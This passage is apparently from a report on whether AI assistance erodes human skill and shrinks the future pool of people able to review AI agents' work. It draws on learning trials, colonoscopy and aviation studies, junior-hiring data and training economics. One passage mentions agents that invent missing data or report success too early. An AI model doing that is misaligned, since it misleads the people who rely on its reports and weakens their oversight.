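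### Does help now mean worse work later?

Experiments on other kinds of work have found similar effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but they did worse and were more likely to give up when they had to work without it. Giving up early would be a serious weakness in a reviewer, because important faults can take a long time to find.

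Gains from using AI at work often disappear when people stop using it. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI for data-science tasks. The consultants could do more with the AI, but not once they lost access, and the researchers compared it to an "exoskeleton". The consultants may not have lost any skill, but they hadn't gained much from doing the tasks, which is a problem if an employer expects them to supervise such work later.

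*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, shows that the design of the AI matters. Some Turkish high-school students used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, some used a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some had no AI. Both AI groups did better in practice than the students without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practiced without AI, but students who had used the tutor did about as well.

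Some evidence suggests that AI can also speed up learning. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor inside a code editor that taught programmers to write better instructions for AI systems, mainly by asking them questions. Fifteen developers at one organisation improved a great deal after an hour. The study didn't compare the tutor with a human teacher or a manual, and it has not yet measured how much people remember later. Writing good instructions is also a much narrower skill than judging a payroll program.

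The long-term effects are less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that recent cohorts of learners practise differently from earlier ones, in a way that fits practising with AI. The difference comes from the newcomers, not from established users changing their habits, and the paper doesn't claim to prove that AI caused it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that, across the field, controlled experiments can measure learning but cover few people for a short time, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't measure learning. So nobody yet knows whether AI is reducing learning on a large scale.

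### Surgeons who no longer needed a second pair of hands

Surgical robots show what can happen over a longer period when technology takes away a trainee's part in the work. A surgeon controls the robot's instruments from a console, so these robots aren't AI agents, but they changed who does the work, as agents are doing.

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he also interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needed trainees' help, and they learned by taking on more and more of each operation. With the robot, Beane explained in Robohub, one surgeon can do most of the procedure alone. He told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

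Surgeons' training suffered without anyone intending it. Senior surgeons could now operate without waiting for a trainee, and hospitals had good reason to prefer this for the sake of the patient being treated. Trainees still attended the operations, but they mostly watched, which wasn't enough to make them competent.

A minority learned anyway, in ways that their hospitals discouraged or overlooked. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed away from real operations, even though their teachers valued practice on patients. They operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules called for more. Beane calls this "shadow learning". It produced some capable robotic surgeons, but they tended to be very narrowly trained, and the supply of experts fell relative to demand.

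Like surgical robots, AI agents let experts work with less help, and novices used to learn by giving that help. But a junior programmer can practise at home on a cheap laptop, while a trainee surgeon can't buy a robot or find patients. Juniors outside surgery may therefore find it easier to make up for lost practice. Beane observed and interviewed surgeons without assigning them to different kinds of training, so his study is better evidence of how they lost practice than of how much skill they lost.

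### Doctors who had used AI for three months

For people who are already experts, the danger is deskilling, or losing skills they have. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a good measure of skill because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

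In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date determined whether it was switched on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

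The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the system was introduced.

That last number could change how people interpret earlier trials, many of which found that doctors detect more growths with AI than without it. If doctors who regularly use AI get worse at detecting growths without it, some of the apparent benefit may come from a weaker comparison group.

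There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the whole fall. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that heavier workloads and tiredness could explain the result.

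The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%. Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, which might partly be regression to the mean, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

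Osmani also objects that three months is very little time for doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the ability but changed their habits, for example by relaxing because they were used to a system that points things out. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

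Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They don't think this is necessarily harmful, as long as hospitals maintain the skills people need when the AI fails or misleads them. The difference between lost ability and lost attention matters to employers because a reminder or a few days' practice might restore attention, but relearning a skill could take much longer.

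### A trial that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial gives some reason to think the effect is temporary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish paper. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Such growths are easier to record than adenomas, but counting them is less well tested as a measure of quality.

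| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more growths while the AI was on. Afterwards, they found growths at practically the same rate as before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patient groups. The unadjusted rate was higher, but the last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors find fewer growths, and the adjustment covered differences such as these. Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of the improvement to last, and the result is disappointing for anyone hoping that AI assistance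 would also train people.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may make doctors perform worse without it only while they are used to having it. If so, an employer could reverse the effect fairly easily, but the effect would matter most in ordinary work, where people use AI all the time and have to notice when it is wrong.

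The Norwegian trial may also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group would also normally have improved with experience between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline, has the same problem.

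*Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' skills and found only the Polish study. Together, the Polish and Norwegian results suggest that experts may do worse when their AI is off, but there is little sign so far that they permanently lose the skill.

### Which of a pilot's skills fade

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. In reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers cited a study by Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) as evidence that too much automation weakens manual flying. That study asked pilots to land in a simulator without the usual automation. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of performance than total experience.

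In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation to see which skills suffer. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan their instruments, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

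The skills that held up least well in that study are the ones closest to reviewing, because a reviewer also has to keep in mind what the agent should be doing and notice when something doesn't fit. The analogy is limited, though, because pilots have to act within seconds and much of their work is physical, while someone reviewing a spreadsheet can stop and look things up. Haslbeck and Hörmann also compared pilots with different jobs, who may differ in more than how often they land.

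### Does less skill mean worse review?

The argument that AI weakens future review depends on three claims: novices learn less when AI does the work, experts lose skills they already had, and either effect makes people worse at reviewing.

Randomised experiments have found that the first claim holds for people who let AI do most of the thinking, but it doesn't seem to hold for people who use AI mainly to understand the work. For the second claim, there are only observational or before-and-after studies of colonoscopy, which have mixed results, and some supporting evidence from pilots.

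None of these studies tested the third claim. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest, since finding errors in someone else's code is a large part of reviewing it. But participants knew the questions were about errors, while a real reviewer has to suspect an error without being told there is one. Finding a growth in a patient's bowel is also a different task from deciding whether an AI system has missed one.

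The third claim is still likely true for much professional work. Experts usually catch more errors than novices, and if people stop becoming experts, there is no obvious reason to expect their reviewing to stay as good. Even a moderate loss of skill would matter. If reviewer A in the earlier example caught 60% of the flawed outputs instead of 80%, the flawed share of accepted work would almost double, from about 5% to 10%.

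Working with agents might teach people things about review that doing the work by hand doesn't. Someone who has supervised an agent for a year may know that it tends to invent missing data or to report success too early. A programmer who never uses agents could write better code and still be slower to suspect these faults. If that knowledge matters a lot, people could lose some of their skill at doing the work by hand and still review agents about as well as before.

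An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign new employees to spend their first six months doing the work by hand, delegating it to an agent, or doing it themselves with an agent that explains it. All three groups would then review the same agent outputs, some with planted errors, and the researchers would compare their detection and false alarm rates. They would need to test people again a year later, because those who started with an agent might catch up. The experiment would be expensive, and an employer might not want to slow down a third of its new staff.

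## Is AI reducing the hiring and training of juniors?

Since late 2022, American employers have employed fewer young workers in jobs where AI can do most of the work, and studies in Britain and Sweden have found similar patterns. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. They know even less about whether the juniors who still get hired are learning enough to review work later.

### A 19% gap

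The best-known figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed full-time employees at a fixed set of ADP's clients, between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compared what happened to workers aged 22 to 25 in each group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

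Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 at the start. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in other jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 2%.

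Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. If customers had started buying less software, for example, experienced programmers should have suffered too. The gap for young workers has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15%.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired less. Reduced hiring can shrink a young age group quickly, because people soon age out of it. Suppose a firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring 20 a year instead, it will have 80 such workers four years later without dismissing anyone.

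Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that points towards AI in particular. They used Anthropic's data on whether people have its Claude models do a task outright or help them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over the whole task, and this pattern weakened steadily with age. There was no similar decline in occupations where people mainly use AI as a helper.

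### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the decline on American interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. But British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* objects that there is no clear reason for higher rates to hurt AI-exposed jobs more than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

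Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed of the five groups. The ranges are approximate and are based on the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
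| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not fit office work very well.

Leaving out technology firms or computer jobs barely changes the result, which is evidence against another common explanation, that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The most exposed jobs as a group did grow unusually fast in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they had lost that lead by November 2022. If the decline were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but the most exposed jobs have since fallen about 17 points behind.

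Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. But the adjustment is hard to interpret, because most graduates work in exposed jobs. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people get from a degree, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. If demand for graduates fell for some other reason, or if the pandemic left students less well prepared, the smaller, adjusted estimate is closer to the truth. Payroll records aren't enough to tell which is right. Education probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because a gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates.

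ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points at these firms but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. So the decline looks real in the office jobs where agents do much of their work, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans.

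### Firms that brought in AI

All of these comparisons rely on what AI could do in an occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had actually started using it. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. They used online résumés to count junior and senior employees at each firm.

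Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to the other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gave about the same result. That comparison accounts for anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big contract, but not for something that specifically makes juniors less attractive to adopters.

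Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which seems a little early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was a few months old and few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. They couldn't test this directly, and if firms expected too much, some of the junior jobs may come back. When they lined firms up by the date of each firm's first AI job advertisement, the decline started about two quarters after that date and wasn't visible before it, which supports their case.

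This study counts firms as non-adopters if they use AI but didn't advertise for anyone to install it, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The adoption data also stop in March 2025, before agents did as much work as they do now.

The British evidence is less direct. According to ITPro's *Are we facing an AI-fueled talent pipeline time bomb?*, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that firms whose jobs are highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%. They were also 16.3% less likely to post new vacancies. He told ITPro that part of the reduction is "definitely causal". He may be right, but a study of exposure can't show it, because exposed firms also differ from others in other ways. The same problem applies to Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), which found in American Census data that employment fell more in industries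 where AI can automate more junior tasks.

A Swedish study by Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) avoids some of this problem by comparing jobs at the same employer. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly.

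### Is remote work to blame?

Most jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. Managers find it harder to train and supervise someone they rarely see, so firms that let people work remotely have a reason to prefer experienced staff.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to juniors has fallen by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019. The study ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77.

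Analyzed separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI predict similar falls in the junior share of hires. In the firm-level analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in remote-work exposure goes with a fall of 1.9 points, and the same increase in AI exposure goes with a fall of 1.6 points. When the researchers included both in one analysis, the remote-work figure was still 1.6 points, but the AI figure dropped to about 0.5, which might be due to chance.

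The combined analysis depends on jobs where exposure to remote work and exposure to AI differ. Bank tellers, for example, can't work from home but do many tasks that AI could speed up, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. If the junior share fell in jobs like the therapist's but not in jobs like the teller's, remote work would explain the decline better than AI.

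In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell behind even where remote work was impossible. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. The findings may differ because of the data. Payroll records show people's ages and jobs reliably but cover only some of ADP's clients. The résumés cover four countries, but people write their own, and software estimates how junior each job is.

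Lambert and Schindler's other test is more persuasive. They compared firms that had offered remote or hybrid work in their job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 with other firms that had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The junior share of hires later fell by around a percentage point more at the firms that had offered remote work. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent measure of actual AI use, so the test shows that remote work matters but doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

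*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), by researchers connected with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reaches a stronger conclusion, estimating that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. In the comparison behind this estimate, as described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), unemployment rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024 among young graduates in jobs that people can do remotely, but fell slightly among older workers in the same fields. There was little difference between young and old in in-person jobs like nursing.

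Those years came mostly before firms had capable agents. Emma Harrington, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the findings could change over the next few years (*Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds*, 2026). Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). The unemployment rate isn't a very good measure of whether juniors are getting started in their field, because a trained programmer who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

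Pay data also give some support to the remote-work explanation. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple, found lower earnings among new workers in remote-friendly occupations and no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones (Temple University, 2026).

The strongest evidence that AI isn't reducing junior hiring comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used AI and matched the answers to government employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that the Danish study found AI use had little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They think studies of exposure to AI may find larger effects because those studies count the effects of remote work as effects of AI. The Danish researchers had the advantage of knowing who used AI. But earnings and hours mostly describe people who already have jobs, so they could stay the same while firms hired fewer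 graduates.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't show whether AI or remote work caused it, either. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler use the same chart but put the sharp drop in late 2022. Deming also suggests that the two causes are connected, because remote work turned office tasks into written, digital pieces that AI could take over. If so, it may not make much sense to divide the blame precisely between them.

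AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some office jobs. The decline has affected young people but not their older colleagues, mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and it reached firms soon after they started recruiting AI staff. Something other than AI is unlikely to explain this whole pattern. Remote work has probably reduced junior hiring too, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each contributed. The cause matters for the supply of reviewers mainly because it affects what could help. Lambert and Schindler expect firms to get better at training people remotely, but that wouldn't do much for juniors whose tasks are now done by an agent.

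### What juniors still get to do

A firm can hire as many juniors as before but teach them less. If an accounting firm still takes on 50 trainees a year but an agent now reconciles the accounts they used to practise on, the firm's payroll records won't show the lost practice.

Job advertisements give some idea of how juniors' work is changing. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match about 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of work tasks. After 2023, at firms that had adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors. Tasks typical of seniors did not become noticeably more common in the junior advertisements. This weakens the hope that juniors will simply move on to harder work, although advertisements are only a rough guide to the work people do.

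McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* describes a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, in which a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic, skill-building tasks that juniors learn from. Yet nearly three times as many respondents expected AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 as expected it to decrease hiring. Both answers could be accurate, since a firm might hire more juniors but give each of them fewer such tasks.

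These are executives' impressions, and McKinsey is a consultancy that advises firms on this kind of reorganisation. Hiring forecasts also seem to vary a lot with who runs the survey. ITPro cites research by IDC, a market-research firm, in which 66% of enterprises expected entry-level hiring to slow. The survey answer about lost tasks is more useful because it describes something that has already happened. It doesn't show whether the firms replaced those tasks with other training, or how much trainees had learned from them. Reconciling accounts, for example, teaches a trainee a lot at first but probably very little after hundreds of repetitions.

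If remote work is part of the cause, the juniors who do get hired may also be learning less. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which female software engineers got more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and the increase was largest for the younger ones. It is striking that distance matters even for code review, which can take place entirely online.

### From fewer juniors to fewer reviewers

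The number of people who become able to review in a given year depends on how many juniors employers hired some years earlier, how many of them stayed in the field, and how many of those who stayed became good enough. Some reviewers also come by other routes, such as from a related job. The table uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

| | At present | A fifth fewer hires | Same hires, less training |
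|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors hired | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Share who stay in the field | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of stayers who become competent | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Reviewers from other routes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New reviewers | 50 | 42 | 40 |

In this example, cutting hiring by a fifth reduces the number of new reviewers by 16%, because some reviewers come from elsewhere. Weaker training reduces the number slightly more, but doesn't show up in hiring figures. Better retention could make up for lower hiring. If 62.5% of the 80 juniors stayed instead of 50%, there would again be 50 new reviewers.

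Researchers have measured hiring well, but they know much less about the other links. In early evidence on retention, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave, compared with juniors elsewhere, and slightly more likely to be promoted. This could mean that firms are looking after the juniors they have, but people also stay when other employers aren't hiring. McKinsey warns that the employees most engaged with AI are the most likely to leave. It is too early to know how many people hired since 2022 will still be in their field in ten years.

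Nobody has measured what share of today's juniors will become competent reviewers. The experiments on learning with AI lasted only hours or months, which is too short to tell. Promotion records don't settle it either, because a firm may promote someone to fill a senior job whether or not that person can spot errors such as a leaked label.

Other entry routes are still mostly speculative. McKinsey suggests recruiting people without degrees who have learned through experience, and a consultant told ITPro that young people might start businesses and later bring what they learn back to larger firms. For now, many employers seem to be hiring experienced people. In the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, senior hires were 5% to 21% above their pre-pandemic average, while entry-level hires were 14% to 29% below it. A firm that hires a senior from a competitor meets its own need but doesn't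 add to the number of experts.

Estimates of when a shortage might appear are also only guesses. Liz Eversoll, who runs a company that sells training and recruitment services, told ITPro that firms that let entry-level hiring shrink would feel it most in five to seven years. The total number of reviewers would change slowly at first, because most of today's reviewers will keep working for a long time. If reviewers work for 30 years, losing 8 of every 50 new ones shrinks the total by about half a percent a year, or roughly 5% after a decade. Review work can grow much faster than that, as agents' pull requests on GitHub did in 2026, so software firms could run short of reviewers long before the missing juniors would have been ready to review.

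## Why might employers train too few future reviewers?

An employer that will need skilled reviewers in ten years may not start training them now, because it would pay for the training but might not benefit from it. A rival can wait until the training is over and then offer the new expert a better salary.

### Who pays for training

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful at one firm, from general training, which is useful at many. A firm can pay to teach someone its own rules on overtime during sick leave without rivals offering that person more for the knowledge. But many firms would pay extra for someone who can spot label leakage. An employer that teaches this skill has to match rivals' offers to keep the worker, so it struggles to earn back the cost of the training.

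Workers could pay for general training themselves, but most juniors have little money. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that they have instead done routine work in exchange for training. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, so the firm made money while the lawyer learned.

Suppose an accounting firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and spends $30,000 of senior staff's time on teaching. If the trainee's work is worth $100,000, the firm makes $10,000 a year and loses nothing if the trainee later leaves. But if an agent takes over much of the work and the trainee's share is worth only $50,000, the firm loses $40,000 a year. It could break even by cutting the salary to $20,000, but few trainees could live on that.

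Trainees can't easily borrow the difference either. In Epoch AI's interview *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, Garicano points out that a lender can't repossess somebody's skills. An investor could instead buy a share of a trainee's future income, but the trainee would then have less reason to work hard. Football is an exception, since a club that trains a player can collect a fee when the player moves to another club.

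Employers could instead make trainees sign contracts to stay for several years. The engineer's blog post *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* (emptysqua.re) argues that such contracts would maintain the supply of senior engineers but lower profits, salaries and production, because engineers could no longer move to the jobs that suit them best.

### When is a trainee still worth taking on?

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the bargain in which juniors do simple work in exchange for training. The senior teaches gradually, because a junior who learned everything in the first month could leave in the second. AI weakens this bargain by doing the simple work that juniors used to offer, but it can also strengthen it by making a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to gain from training one.

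The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the constant *e* (about 2.72), training is sure to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and may eventually stop being worthwhile.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a trainee produces, and the trainee can quit at any time and live on what they can produce alone. A trained worker produces *V* a year, and people discount the future at rate *r* a year. With *s* years of training left, the trainee will stay only if they can produce no more than *V* × *e*^(−*rs*) a year alone. If the firm taught them faster, they could produce more than this and would leave.

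Over *T* years of training, the trainee's work is then worth *V* × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) to the firm in today's money. Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level of skill. The most profitable length is 1/*r* years, with the trainee starting at *V*/*e*, or about 37% of a trained worker's output. AI affects this arrangement only if it can produce at least that much. A trainee at that level then adds nothing, so the firm has to train them to a higher level before getting any useful work in return.

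The table uses invented numbers, with a trained worker who produces $400,000 a year and a discount rate of 20%.

| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the trainee's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4 | 5 years | $736,000 |
| $200,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $693,000 |
| $333,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $304,000 |

At a ratio of 4, training is as long and as profitable as it would be if AI did none of the junior's work. At a ratio of 2, training is about a third shorter, but the firm gains only 6% less. The gain then falls quickly as AI approaches the level of a trained worker. If hiring and training someone cost the firm $500,000, training would still pay at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2. A ratio below *e* is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean that firms will stop training.

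Shorter training may even be good for the supply of reviewers. In this model, seniors prolong training because they profit from juniors' cheap work. If AI makes that less profitable, the juniors who still get trained finish sooner. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary law firm, where junior lawyers start with more advanced work and need less time to learn the rest. But the firm gets fewer years of work from each of them, so it has less reason to hire them.

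Garicano told Epoch AI that nobody had yet estimated the ratio for a real profession, and he shared his interviewer's worry that any estimate would soon be out of date. The paper's two published abstracts also define the ratio slightly differently. One divides by the output of AI working alone, while the version in *Training in the Age of AI* that covers careers in general divides by the output of the novice who just outperforms the AI.

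The ratio would be especially hard to measure for reviewers. Much of a reviewer's value comes from preventing mistakes, which an employer may not notice for years. A firm that counts only finished work could underestimate what a trained reviewer is worth and stop training people too early.

### Learning from less skilled experts

Garicano and Rayo look at one senior and one junior at a time. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy and shows that automation can slow growth even if every junior still has a job.

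In his model, people spend one working period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert, pick up the expert's tacit knowledge, and become exactly as skilled as the expert was. This knowledge includes much of what a reviewer needs, such as how to notice an anomaly that standard checks miss. Because each working expert needs more than one novice, the best experts pass on their skills to several people, and the average skill level rises from one generation to the next.

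In Ide's main numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices on average. If there are 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts employ all the novices and the other 41 employ none. Then machines take over some of the novices' tasks, and each working expert needs only 1.2 novices. The best experts let some novices go, and the next-best experts hire them. All 100 novices still have jobs, but they are now spread among the best 83 experts, so some novices learn from experts who previously taught no one.

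Output rises by 68% at first, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can work. But growth falls from about 30% per period to under 10%. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate suggests, then after about 30 years output is no higher than it would have been without the new machines, and ten years later it is 16% lower.

Novices would like to pay to stay with the best experts because staying would raise their future earnings, but in the model they can't borrow, and the top experts already pay them nothing. (Ide treats long hours for low pay at elite banks and law firms as the real-world equivalent.) The best experts therefore can't collect what their teaching is worth to later generations, and they automate more than would be best for everyone.

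Ide's numbers are illustrative, and modest changes to them can greatly change the result. If the cost of the machines is left out, his formulas imply that automation reduces the combined income of present and future generations by more than a sixth at his discount rate of about 4% a year, but raises it slightly at 5%.

The size of the effect also depends on how much better the best experts are than the rest. In the example, an expert who ranks above 99% of the others is ten times as productive as the worst. If that expert were only 1.6 times as productive as the worst, output would take about 190 years to fall below its old path. The mechanism is therefore most worrying in fields where a few people are far better than everyone else, and much less worrying where most competent reviewers would catch the same faults.

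Automation could also free experts to take on more projects and therefore more novices. In the example, each expert would have to run 42% more projects to employ as many novices as before. Whether they could do so depends on how much supervision the agents need. An agent that produces a week's work in an hour may save its supervisor little time if checking the work takes days. The firms Chen and Stratton followed spent longer on reviews once they started using coding agents.

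Ide discusses two other reasons the damage might be small. Automating a task that teaches novices nothing does no harm, and an expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better. He also finds that technology raises growth if it creates valuable new work for novices, because the best experts then hire more of them.

### What happens when practice falls

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as agents get cheaper, the main limit on what an economy can gain from them is people's capacity to check their work. They also describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which agents take over the routine work through which juniors learned to check.

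They describe the amount of expertise in an economy with this equation:

growth of expertise = δ × (education)^γ × (practice + σ × simulation)^(1−γ) − *d* × expertise.

The first part is what people learn. δ is how quickly study and practice turn into expertise, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much theory matters compared with practice. σ, also between 0 and 1, is how useful an hour of simulation (practice on artificial cases) is compared with an hour of real work. The last part is the expertise the economy loses each year, where *d* is the share lost, for example because people retire or their knowledge goes out of date.

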